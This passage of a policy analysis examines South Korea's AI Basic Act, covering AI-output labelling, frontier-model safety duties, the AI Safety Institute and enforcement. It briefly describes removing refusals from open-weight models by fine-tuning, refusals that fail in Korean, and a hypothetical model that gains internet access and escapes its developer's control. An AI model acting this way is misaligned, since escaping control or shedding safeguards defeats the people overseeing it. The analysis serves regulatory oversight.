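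If someone crops the image to a quarter of its size, 250,000 pixels remain and the error doubles to 0.1. The watermark is still ten times larger than the error, provided that the detector can match the crop to the right part of the pattern. Compression can do more damage. Video platforms usually compress uploads, which discards fine detail, including some of the watermark. If only a tenth of the watermark's strength survives in the full image, the result is 0.1 against an error of 0.05, too close for a reliable answer. Developers therefore train modern watermarks on cropped and compressed copies so that they survive ordinary editing.

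Deliberate removal is harder to resist. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack on several image watermarks that needed no access to the detectors and cut the detection rate to 43% even for the most resistant method. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removed 95.7% of hidden watermarks with hardly any loss of image quality. Both results concern still images and skilled attackers, so they do not show how often a video watermark survives a normal upload.

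The visible logo that Korea requires on realistic clips is easy to remove. Days after OpenAI released Sora 2, 404 Media found about half a dozen websites that could erase its logo within minutes (*Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, 2025). Metadata can fail even when nobody attacks it. The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video containing C2PA metadata to eight platforms in October 2025, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real.

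Korean critics make the same point without test results. Park notes that people can remove a visible mark by cropping an image or trimming a clip. Hidden marks will work only if platforms agree on technical standards and build shared tools to detect them, and the Act does not require them to. 정주연 adds that text loses its label when someone copies and pastes it, and that screenshots and re-uploads can remove marks from images and videos. People who see "made with AI" on everything may also stop noticing it, including on the few clips that could do serious harm.

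정주연 wants strong labels for dangerous content, such as deepfakes of real people and false information about elections, and lighter rules or none for translation, short advertising texts and camera filters. 정주연 also opposes making any one standard compulsory, because of the cost to start-ups, and would let companies choose their method. Platforms would then have to recognize many different marks, which would make the cooperation Park wants harder to achieve. MSIT defends the marks as a minimum safeguard against deepfake abuse, according to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, and has promised to refine the Guideline during the grace period.

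Labels are still worth keeping despite the removal figures. Many people who repost a clip don't want to deceive anyone and will leave the logo in place. A label also helps the studio's own viewers if the studio is honest. But it is odd that a provider can satisfy the rule for realistic clips with only a visible logo. If someone cuts it off, nothing remains for a platform or an investigator to find. Adding a hidden watermark would make removal harder, and the rules allow providers to use both.

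There seems to be no public survey of how many services have complied since January 2026. MSIT is investigating only exceptional cases during the grace period, so the lack of penalties does not show that services are complying. Companies sent MSIT's support desk many enquiries about transparency, which shows that they were unsure of the rules but not whether they followed them. Large providers probably had the least to change, because the Guideline accepts logos such as those of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Sora as visible marks.

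### Bills to change the labelling duty

안 reports that two of the amendment bills from July 2026 concern labels. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers want to exempt output where AI only helped with simple editing, such as generating a background or correcting colours. BSA, the software trade association, asked the government in 2025 to exclude minor modifications from the transparency duties.

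Colour correction is a good candidate for an exemption, since people would ignore labels if every brightened holiday photo carried one. Generating a background, however, can deceive viewers. If the studio films a real reporter on a dry street and has AI replace the street with a flood, the edit changes only the background, but the video now shows a flood that did not happen. The exemption would be safer if it applied only to edits that do not change what the picture appears to show, or if it left the duty for realistic output untouched.

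Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposes that developers add machine-readable marks, and that companies building services on their models add labels people can recognize. A developer could then build the hidden mark into the model once, and every service that used the model would pass it on. This would also deal with the problem of clips that carry only a logo. The proposal would work less well for models that anyone can download and modify, because users can often switch the mark off.

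The division resembles Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, but a different party would add the visible label. Under EU law, the studio must disclose a deepfake because it is the deployer. Under Ahn's bill, the company running the generator would have to add the label, and the studio could still post the clip without its logo. According to Shin & Kim, a separate bill to amend the Network Act, Korea's main law on online services, would require those who publish advertisements to label AI-generated content. The studio would then also have to label the flood clip if it used the clip to sell something, but not if it posted the clip as news.

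## Safety duties for frontier models and the role of the AI Safety Institute

The duties in Article 32 depend mainly on how much computation was used to train an AI, whereas the duties described so far depend on what the product does, such as scoring borrowers or making videos. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model that can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. The company cannot list all the model's uses in advance, and some of the most dangerous, such as helping an attacker break into a power company's network, are not products that anyone sells. Article 32 therefore requires the company itself to deal with the model's risks, whatever its customers later do with it.

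### What Article 32 requires

The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. In our example, the company might discover before release that its model can break into 30 of 100 test networks. It could train the model to refuse such requests, test it again, and then watch for customers who get around the refusals. Its submission would describe this work. The company does not need the minister's approval before releasing the model.

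The Act contains only one condition for the safety duties, a level of training compute that the government sets by decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations. According to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), the AI must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. Elsewhere in the filing, BSA treats any AI above 10^26 operations as covered, which would leave the other two conditions with no purpose.

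Both extra conditions can weaken the duty. A model that was among the most advanced in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028, and its developer could then argue that Article 32 no longer applies, even if the model is still as good at breaking into networks. The condition on risk is also circular. A company has to judge whether its model is dangerous before it knows whether it must assess the danger, so a company that looks less carefully is more likely to conclude that it has no duties.

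The Ministry of Science and ICT justified the threshold by citing progress in AI technology and foreign practice, including a US standard of 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that. The ministry gave no evidence that models become dangerous at that level. An English translation of its announcement mentions operations "per second", but the threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, however long training takes.

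### Estimating training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers commonly estimate training compute with this formula:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

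| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | Just below the threshold |
| 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above the threshold |

A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens. Because the formula is approximate, a developer with an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 would need records from its own computers to be sure whether its model is over the threshold. It would be if the true figure were 5 per cent higher.

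Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. SK Telecom's A.X K1, a Korean model from around the time the Act took effect, has 519 billion parameters but uses about 33 billion of them for each token. Its developer reported training it on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold.

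### What counts as training

In July 2026, MSIT published a draft Notice on how to carry out Article 32. BSA's filing of 24 August describes it in detail. The draft counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". An operator may leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the AI's capabilities, but the draft doesn't define "substantial contribution".

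That gap matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers use it to teach models to reason through problems and use tools. For each token in an attempt, the model needs about two operations per parameter to write it and about six more to learn from it.

Suppose the developer of the first model in the table adds reinforcement learning with 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts. If making the attempts and learning from them both count, this adds 4.8 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.008 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If only the learning counts, the total is 9.96 × 10^25, which is below it. The draft's broad wording suggests that both steps count, since the model could not learn without making the attempts. But the developer could argue that failed attempts contributed nothing.

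Data preparation raises a similar problem. A developer might have a 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens of training text for its successor. This takes about 8 × 10^24 operations, which would put the successor over the threshold if its total were otherwise 9.6 × 10^25. It isn't clear whether this counts as "pre-processing" or as ordinary use of an older model. If another company's model wrote the text, the developer may not even know how much computation that took.

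By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning adds little computation. A company that adapts the 400-billion-parameter model with 10 billion tokens of legal documents performs 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or 0.024 per cent of the threshold. BSA worries that routine adaptation could trigger Article 32, because the draft imposes full duties on an operator whose "substantial modification" brings an AI within its scope. This is unlikely unless the original model was already close to the threshold. However, the company adapting the model usually doesn't know how close it was, so it cannot do the calculation. MSIT could remove most of the worry by exempting changes that use less than, say, 1 per cent of the threshold.

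### Which models are covered

In January 2026, the government believed that no existing model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The government has apparently not published a list of covered models since.

That statement was doubtful from the start, at least on compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated in 2025 that xAI had trained its Grok 4 model with about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. The government may have given little weight to outside estimates, or concluded that Grok 4 did not meet one of the other conditions. If it was the latter, MSIT should explain why, because other developers need to know what kind of risk would bring their models within Article 32.

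By late 2026, at least one foreign model very likely qualifies. Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it from the number of chips and the length of training. But in September the Korean press was discussing calls to slow AI development, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a series of safety incidents (정현정, 2026, *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*). A model that people discuss in those terms very probably uses the most advanced technology and poses a widespread risk.

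Korean models are probably still below the threshold. A model like A.X K1 would need about 50 times as much computation to reach it. So for now, Article 32 mostly concerns foreign companies, above all American ones. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises US companies to assess their compliance before launching in Korea, especially if they offer generative, high-impact or large-scale advanced AI.

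### Reporting incidents

The draft Notice defines an AI-related safety incident as a case where a malfunction or similar cause turns a risk into reality or seriously harms public safety. "Risk" means the likelihood of harm to someone's life, body or fundamental rights, together with how severe that harm could be.

The operator would report each incident to MSIT in three stages. Suppose a covered model wrongly shuts down a hospital's emergency call system, and its developer finds out at 10 a.m. on 1 June.

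| Report | Time limit in the draft | Latest date in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The incident has occurred | 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 10 a.m. on 2 June |
| Initial response | 7 days after the first report | 9 June, if the first report was on 2 June |
| Results | 15 days after the first report | 17 June, on the same assumption |

The last report must give the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

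BSA accepts that companies should report serious incidents but considers these definitions too vague. It notes that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, free expression and property. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone arguably infringes one of them, and a developer with 100 million users might face such complaints every hour. BSA would limit reports to harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage. That would exclude trivial cases, but it could also exclude a large leak of private conversations, which might injure nobody. A threshold based on the number of people affected would deal with such leaks better.

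BSA also asks whether harm to the "body" must be physical. The Korean version of its filing quotes the draft as referring to the safety of life and body, so physical harm is the natural reading. The draft doesn't specify how serious an injury must be.

It is harder to decide when the 24 hours should start. A developer may suspect an incident on Monday, think it likely on Tuesday and confirm it on Friday. BSA wants longer limits, like those it finds in EU and Californian law, and wants the time to run only from confirmation. But a company could then delay its report by investigating slowly. It would be safer to require a short first report once the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and let it correct the details later. BSA has a stronger case on the final report, because finding out why a neural network behaved as it did can easily take more than 15 days.

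The draft also does not specify who in the supply chain has to report. The hospital in our example may have bought its system from a deployer, and the developer will not hear of the failure unless the hospital or the deployer tells it. BSA asks that no company be held responsible for failing to report what it could not reasonably have known. This is reasonable, provided that deployers have to pass on what they learn, because otherwise a developer could avoid having to report by not asking.

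### A draft still waiting

MSIT had not adopted the Notice by 29 October 2026, according to 박. Article 32 has been in force since January, so its duties already apply to covered developers, but the only detailed instructions are in a non-binding Guideline.

The two main business groups disagree about when MSIT should finalize the Notice. The business federation FKI asked MSIT to finalize it quickly because companies do not know what to prepare. BSA asked MSIT to wait until the AI Basic Act working group has finished its review, which BSA expects to cover whether compute is still a suitable criterion and whether the duties should apply to models or systems. If MSIT finalizes the Notice before then, companies might build reporting procedures in 2026 and have to rebuild them in 2027.

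FKI and BSA probably make different requests because a clear rule would affect their members differently. FKI's members are mostly Korean companies that Article 32 does not yet reach, so the rule would place little burden on them. BSA's members include companies that it would bind immediately. A complete review could also take a long time, since the National Assembly would have to pass any change to the Act. MSIT could adopt the rules on incident reports now and define a substantial modification later, because that definition is disputed, while nobody in the debate denies that a developer should report a death.

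### The AI Safety Institute

Article 12 provides for an AI Safety Institute to analyse AI risks, study safety policy, evaluation methods and safety technology, and cooperate internationally. The institute also supports AI safety work under Article 32. It opened on 27 November 2024 as part of ETRI, a state-funded electronics and telecommunications research institute, and is based in Seongnam, south of Seoul.

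According to 정현정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, the institute tests recent Korean and foreign models for potentially dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told 김 of ZDNet Korea in a November 2026 interview that the institute's work has included evaluating the models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models. It also took part in evaluations before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly put AI into use, he said, and worked with a research institute in Singapore to study how to test agents.

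Testing in Korean is one of the institute's most useful contributions. The director noted that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean. A developer may train its model to refuse requests for poison recipes in English and not notice that the refusal fails in Korean, a failure that foreign test scores would not reveal.

The institute also wants other countries to accept its results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market. It is therefore trying to align its methods with those of the main foreign institutes. In July 2026 it published a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The announcement, 인공지능안전연구소's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), notes that the EU's duties for such models have applied since August 2025. If Korean officials meant, as Jie reports, that Korea's safety duties for frontier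 AI were a world first, they were therefore mistaken.

Funding may limit what the institute can do. The government's draft budget for 2027 gives MSIT 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, according to 박종진 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. This has to pay for work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessment as well as safety tests, so the institute can receive only part of it. The same budget contains 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times as much. The ratio alone does not prove neglect, because computers for training are bound to cost more than staff who run tests, and safety spending would still rise by 36 per cent in a year. However, the director expects tests to become more expensive, because an agent may have to work on a task for hours and repeat it many times.

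### Whether the institute can stop a release

The institute provides evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function. Its director said that the institute neither permits nor halts releases.

The institute also cannot demand access to a model. The director told 김 that companies do not invite the institute to evaluate their models just because it wants to, and that it needs to secure access through diplomacy and legislation. Once a foreign company has released a model, the institute can test it as any customer could, but only with the model's safeguards on. It needs the developer's consent to test what the model could do if someone removed those safeguards, or to look for problems before release.

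MSIT has more power. Under Article 40 it can investigate a suspected breach of Article 32 and order the operator to stop or correct it. If a developer released a covered model without assessing any risks, MSIT could order it to carry out the assessment. MSIT might also argue that the developer must withdraw the model until the assessment is done, although it does not seem to have issued such an order yet. MSIT's position would be weaker if the developer had submitted a careful assessment that found a serious danger and released the model anyway. MSIT would then have to show that the developer had not reduced the risk enough, but Article 32 sets no maximum level of risk.

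The director has also asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share. It would be cut off from outside networks, so a model that went wrong during a test could not damage other systems. The institute would provide the computers and tools, giving developers a practical reason to bring in their models. This could give the institute some access to models without any legal power. The facility would attract Korean start-ups more than OpenAI or Google, which have their own facilities and whose models are the most likely to be covered.

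### A model that its developer has not released

Suppose an American company that offers a chatbot in Korea is training a new model with more than 10^26 operations. During a test, the model gains access to the internet, and the company pauses training to investigate. It has not released the model to anyone. Does Article 32 apply?

The duty in Article 32 arguably applies to an unreleased model that a company keeps on its own computers in the United States, if the company offers a chatbot in Korea. Offering the chatbot makes the company an operator, a model's life cycle includes its training, and nothing in Article 32 expressly limits the duty to models on sale. But the Act defines a developer as a company that builds and provides AI, and the company has not provided this model to anyone. The Act also reaches conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and the unreleased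 model has no such effect until something goes wrong.

The duty more likely begins when the company offers the model to others, and then also covers risks that arose in training. MSIT could ask for records of the test if the company later sold the model in Korea, but could hardly require it to assess the model before then. A Korean developer's position would be slightly different because it acts in Korea. It could still argue, as a bank might about its own scoring model, that a company that provides no AI to others is not an operator.

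The draft Notice would not require a report of this event either, unless the model harmed someone. The model's internet access makes harm more likely, but if the developer discovers it and cuts it off in time, the event is a near miss. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. MSIT could add a similar category for models that escape their developer's control.

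The institute's director proposes a narrower procedure for foreign companies to notify Korea and cooperate when an incident abroad harms Korean users. This would help after an attack on a Korean company's network, but it would not alert Korea to a model that nearly carried one out.

### An open-weight model from abroad

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose a foreign laboratory releases one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a Korean start-up builds a tutoring service on it.

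Under the draft, the developer of a covered AI has the Article 32 duties. The laboratory provides the model to everyone, including people in Korea, so MSIT could reasonably treat the laboratory as an operator. But the laboratory may have no Korean office, staff or income, and it may be too small in Korea to have to appoint a domestic representative. MSIT would then have no practical way to make it submit anything. Because the start-up did not turn the model into a covered one, it would have no Article 32 duties, and in practice nobody would report to MSIT.

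The result changes if the laboratory used 9.99 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. If the start-up then trained the model further with 2 × 10^23 operations, the total would pass 10^26. The start-up could have the full set of duties if MSIT considered the modification substantial, including the duty to assess risks from training done abroad before it received the model. BSA objects that this would put the whole burden on the company with the least information, and proposes that a company that modifies a model should answer only for the risks from its own changes. That is fair to the start-up, but it would leave the original model's risks with a laboratory that has no duty to assess them.

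Dangerous changes often need little computation. Retraining a downloaded model with 400 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens, so that it no longer refuses to help with cyberattacks, would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations by the formula, less than a millionth of the threshold. The developer can't undo the change, monitor that copy or switch it off. Most of the useful safety work on open-weight models, such as testing what they can do without their refusals, therefore has to happen before publication. Article 32 can require this from a Korean developer, but for models from abroad Korea depends on other countries' laws and the developers' own choices.

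### An AI agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, by operating software and outside services. It combines a model with tools, stored information and permissions. A travel company might build one on a covered foreign model and let it read customers' email, cancel bookings and pay by card.

Suppose the agent misreads a message and cancels a wedding party's hotel rooms. The model's developer has duties under Article 32, but the travel company gave the agent access to the bookings. Under the draft's rules, the travel company has no such duties because it did not train any model. If it had used a smaller model below the threshold, neither company would have these duties, even though the guests would still have lost their rooms.

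The Act refers to AI "systems", which could include a whole agent. BSA wants MSIT to confirm that Article 32 applies only to models, since one model may be part of hundreds of systems and the threshold measures the compute used to train the model. That reading follows from the compute threshold, and it means Article 32 cannot be the main rule for agents, because much of an agent's risk comes from its permissions.

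The institute's director told 김 that companies should decide in advance what information an agent may use and what it may do. They should distinguish mistakes that are easy to correct from those that aren't, and require a person's approval before the agent deletes important files or spends money. Since nobody can watch every step, a second AI should monitor the agent, and the company should log the agent's instructions and actions so that an investigator could tell whether the customer gave a bad instruction or the agent misunderstood a good one. The director also warned that an agent can harm people who do not use AI, such as the hotel's other guests if it cancelled the wrong rooms.

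### Compute, perplexity and capability tests

Training compute is useful as a criterion because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it against records of chips and electricity. But the same amount of computation produces better models as methods improve. If a new method reduced the computation needed for a model from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 4 × 10^25 without reducing its ability, the developer would have no duties under Article 32. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses after training, when it may improve its answers by reasoning for longer.

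Another possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Governments or AI companies could limit how well a model may predict text, and raise that limit only after developers show they have adequate safeguards.

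Perplexity would reflect improvements in methods that a compute threshold misses. However, it leaves out much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text. A company near the perplexity limit could therefore stop improving prediction and focus on the training that produces capable agents. Companies would also have to agree on a secret set of test texts, because a model that has already seen a text predicts it unusually well.

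Capability tests directly measure how dangerous a model is. The director of the AI Safety Institute wants cyber tests to follow an AI from finding a weakness to entering the system and reaching its target, because results on separate puzzles are a weaker guide to a real attack. Such tests are slow and expensive, and testers can underestimate a model if they do not find the instructions or tools that bring out its best performance.

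| Measure | When the developer knows the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Better methods, and longer reasoning after training |
| Perplexity | During training | Abilities that come from reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | After training, with repeats after each major change | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |

Korea could use compute to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results to determine what they must do next. A lower compute threshold would then be less of a burden, because a developer whose model proved harmless would have little more to do. The decree's condition on widespread risk is a step towards this, but it applies too early. It helps decide whether a developer must assess the risk at all, when the assessment should determine whether the condition is met.

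### A bill to designate high-risk models

On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other lawmakers proposed letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. According to 안, the sponsors argue that high-performance models are making new threats real and that current law contains only general rules on high-impact AI. Their description of current law overlooks Article 32, but their criticism is reasonable if that article still covers no model in practice.

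Designation could cover a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks but was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The government could also act on new evidence without first changing the decree. Developers would know which of their models carry duties, because they would receive a decision instead of having to interpret vague conditions themselves.

The main difficulty is that the state would have to know what a model can do, yet the AI Safety Institute has no right to test it before release. A designation might come only after a model was widely available, or rest on the developer's own claims. The bill would work much better if it gave the institute a right to test models before release, at least those that companies intend to sell in Korea. A broad power to designate models on security grounds could also create disputes with the United States, because most of the likely candidates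 are American. Clear, published criteria and a right to challenge a designation would reduce that risk.

The government does not want safety rules to slow Korean developers. In September, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that a leading country adjusting its pace is quite different from a country choosing to slow down while it is still catching up. He called for faster progress in research and industry, along with brakes that work against the risks (박종진, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*). Designation is compatible with this position because a duty limited to a few very dangerous models would not affect most Korean research. The bill also amends the AI Basic Act instead of creating a separate law, which fits the government's plan, reported by 서울신문, to use existing laws before writing new ones.

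### A bill on agents' permissions

Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers proposed a bill on AI agents on 25 June. The bill would require operators to set the scope of an agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when it connects to outside systems. For example, a travel company would have to decide whether its agent may cancel a booking without asking the customer.

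This bill deals with the gap in Article 32 more directly than a lower compute threshold would, because it applies to the company that connects the agent to other systems, whatever the size of the model. Careful companies would also have to change little, since they already limit what their software can do.

It may be harder to apply to general-purpose agents that customers connect to their own accounts. The operator can offer settings, but the customer decides whether the agent may read email or make payments. Many people will grant every permission to avoid being interrupted, and others may stop reading the requests if the agent asks for approval 50 times a day. The director's distinction between reversible and irreversible actions would help. An operator could let an agent sort email freely but require confirmation before it sends money, whatever settings the customer has chosen.

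The broadcasting and communications regulator is planning a law on AI users that may also cover agents, so a company could have to follow two sets of rules on the same permissions. The National Assembly could avoid this by putting the duty to limit permissions in one law and having the other refer to it. The bills on agents and high-risk models were both still pending in early August.

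## Enforcement and its timetable, shown on a foreign chatbot provider

A company in Singapore runs a chatbot on a language model it built. It has no office in Korea, but an average of 1.2 million people there used the chatbot each day in the last three months of 2025. Most of them use the free version, so the company's total revenue for the year was only 6 billion won.

### Why the Act applies

The Act covers conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea, as NYCU and Chambers' *A New Era for AI* both explain. That wording covers the company even though its servers are in Singapore and most of its users pay nothing. The company is an operator because it builds AI and offers it to the public. Its chatbot is generative AI, so the company must tell users in advance that the service runs on AI and must mark the output. We can assume the chatbot is not high-impact and its training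 compute is well below 10^26 operations.

Neither account mentions a minimum number of users, so a chatbot with 300 Korean users would have the same duties, though MSIT would probably not notice it. The International Trade Administration advises US companies to prepare their notices in Korean.

### When the company needs a domestic representative

Article 36 applies to operators that have no address or business office in Korea and meet at least one of the four grounds that Shin & Kim list from the final decree.

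| Ground | Threshold | The chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | At least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) | Below |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | At least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) | Below |
| Average daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year | At least 1 million | Above, with 1.2 million |
| Earlier breach | MSIT fined the company for ignoring an order | No |

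The company's user numbers alone therefore require it to have a representative in 2026. The first three tests use figures from the previous year, so a rival that launched in Korea in February 2026 and had 3 million daily users by June could wait until 2027 to appoint one, unless its revenue was high enough to require one sooner.

The government seems to have taken the three figures from the older Network Act, which used the same ones for foreign internet companies, according to a 2019 Shin & Kim note. That law's fourth ground was broader, covering any company that the regulator had asked for documents. Under the AI Basic Act, a small foreign company has to name a contact in Korea for MSIT only after MSIT has ordered it to correct a breach and fined it for not complying, and a contact named that late is less useful.

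IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the thresholds shield all but the largest technology companies. That criticism is fair for the 1 trillion won test, but much less so for the AI revenue test. In Shin & Kim's summary, neither revenue test is limited to sales in Korea. A company that sells 12 billion won of AI services a year, mostly in Europe, might therefore need a representative even if it has only a handful of Korean customers.

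ITIF wants the revenue and user thresholds removed. Size is a poor measure of risk, since a small company can run a dangerous service. But if the government removed the thresholds without replacing them, a student in Lisbon whose free chatbot had 40 Korean users might need a representative too.

According to Shin & Kim, the representative submits the results of safety measures for the largest models, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures that Article 34 requires for high-impact AI. None of these tasks is relevant to an ordinary chatbot. The Singapore company would still have to appoint a representative, who would do little beyond serving as a contact for MSIT. The representative's tasks don't include handling user complaints, so a user in Busan with a complaint would have to contact the company in Singapore.

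### From a complaint to an order

Suppose the grace period has ended and a user complains to MSIT on 1 March 2027. The chatbot never told her that it runs on AI, and the realistic pictures she downloaded from it have no label.

Article 40 allows MSIT to open a fact-finding investigation. The Asia Business Daily reported that MSIT added the article to the bill in one day, at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024. It soon became one of the most disputed parts of the Act, mainly because start-ups feared that competitors or angry customers could trigger an investigation with a malicious complaint. One founder told MSIT that answering one "could destroy a startup in an instant", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

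At that meeting, in April 2025, the ministry said the decree might allow exceptions. The start-ups replied that exceptions without specific criteria would only let officials decide as they liked. Shin & Kim's summary of the final decree mentions no such exceptions. The clearest ground for declining to investigate is the grace period, during which MSIT investigates only in extremely exceptional cases, such as a death or a human rights violation that causes a serious social problem. If the user had complained in March 2026, MSIT would almost certainly have declined to investigate.

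An investigation could go ahead in 2027, though it is harder when the company has no Korean office. Officials cannot simply visit its premises, and answering their questions is not one of the representative's listed tasks. They would probably begin by asking the company in writing for documents. In this case they could also check much of the complaint themselves by opening the chatbot and downloading a picture.

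DLA Piper notes that if MSIT finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct the violation. The order might require the company to label realistic pictures within 30 days. A suspension order would be more serious, since the company might have to switch off its picture generator until the labels worked.

### Which breaches lead to a fine

MSIT can impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for three breaches. Choi lists them as failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and ignoring an order to stop or correct a breach. Any other breach of the duties can lead to a fine only if the company ignores an order to stop or correct it.

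| Breach | Fine at once? | Fine after ignoring an order? |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice that a service uses high-impact or generative AI | Yes | Yes |
| No domestic representative | Yes | Not needed |
| No label on AI output | No | Yes |
| No explanation plan, or another Article 34 measure missing | No | Yes |
| No safety measures for a model covered by Article 32 | No | Yes |
| No impact assessment | No | No, because MSIT cannot order one |

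So the Singapore company could be fined up to 30 million won immediately for the missing notice, but it would pay nothing for the missing labels if it added them when MSIT told it to. This order of severity is odd, because most users already know that a chatbot runs on AI, whereas an unlabelled picture can deceive people who have never heard of the company.

The explanation plan shows the weakness more clearly. Suppose the company that sells the hiring tool operates for two years without one, and MSIT then finds out and gives it a month to write it. If the company complies, it pays no fine, and the applicants the tool rejected in those two years get nothing. A company therefore takes little financial risk by waiting for an order before it complies with this kind of duty.

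Published accounts differ on the grounds for a fine. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a US think tank, Seungmin Helen Lee lists four, including leaks of sensitive information by members of the AI commission. The Act's official translation has separate articles for penalties and administrative fines, and such leaks probably fall under penalties. Lee also writes that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, could be fined up to 30 million won for a missing label. On Shin & Kim's reading, xAI would be fined only if it ignored a corrective order.

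### How much 30 million won is

A company that just reaches the 1 trillion won threshold would pay at most 0.003 per cent of its annual revenue for one breach, an amount it earns in about 16 minutes. If MSIT imposed the maximum for all three breaches, the total of 90 million won would be less than an hour's revenue.

The same fine is heavier for the Singapore company, at 0.5 per cent of its revenue. The cap therefore has the least effect on the companies with the most users and money, which the revenue threshold for representatives is meant to identify.

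Compliance can also cost more than the fine. If a law firm in Seoul charged 5 million won a month to act as representative, the company would pay 60 million won a year to avoid a maximum fine of 30 million. Many companies would comply anyway, because an official finding that they had broken the law could deter business customers and investors. The provider of a free chatbot with few business customers has less reason to worry about such a finding.

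IAPP's article calls the Act largely an empty shell and predicts that real oversight of AI will come from privacy and data protection law. This is plausible for a chatbot that leaks conversations or trains on them unlawfully. Privacy law would help much less with an unlabelled AI-generated picture of a flood, which may contain no personal data.

### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | The National Assembly passes the Act |
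| 21 January 2025 | Promulgation |
| End of June 2025 | MSIT misses its own deadline for the decree |
| 8 September 2025 | MSIT publishes a first draft of the decree |
| 1 October 2025 | Date of the first amending act, No. 21065 |
| 12 November to 22 December 2025 | Formal comment period on the draft decree, with a promise of at least a year without fines |
| 30 December 2025 | The Assembly passes the second amending act, No. 21311 |
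| 20 January 2026 | Promulgation of No. 21311 |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act, the decree and part of No. 21311 take effect; the grace period begins |
| March 2026 | Draft Notice on high-impact AI |
| 21 May 2026 | Draft changes to the decree |
| July 2026 | Draft Notice on safety duties for the largest models |
| 21 July 2026 | The rest of No. 21311 takes effect, including rules on the public sector's use of AI |
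| 29 October 2026 | Both Notices are still drafts |
| 6 November 2026 | The presidential council adopts a framework for AI legislation |
| 22 January 2027 | Earliest end of the grace period |

The last date is only a minimum. In late October, 박 still described the grace period as lasting at least a year, without giving an end date. In July, Seungmin Helen Lee likewise regarded an extension beyond January 2027 as an open question.

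The grace period postpones only enforcement, so the Singapore company has had to give notice and label its output since 22 January 2026. If it is still giving no notice when the grace period ends, MSIT can fine it for what it does from then on. What happens to earlier breaches is less certain. MSIT would probably not try to fine the company for a breach it corrected in June 2026, because that would contradict the purpose of giving companies time to adapt.

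### What happened in the first year

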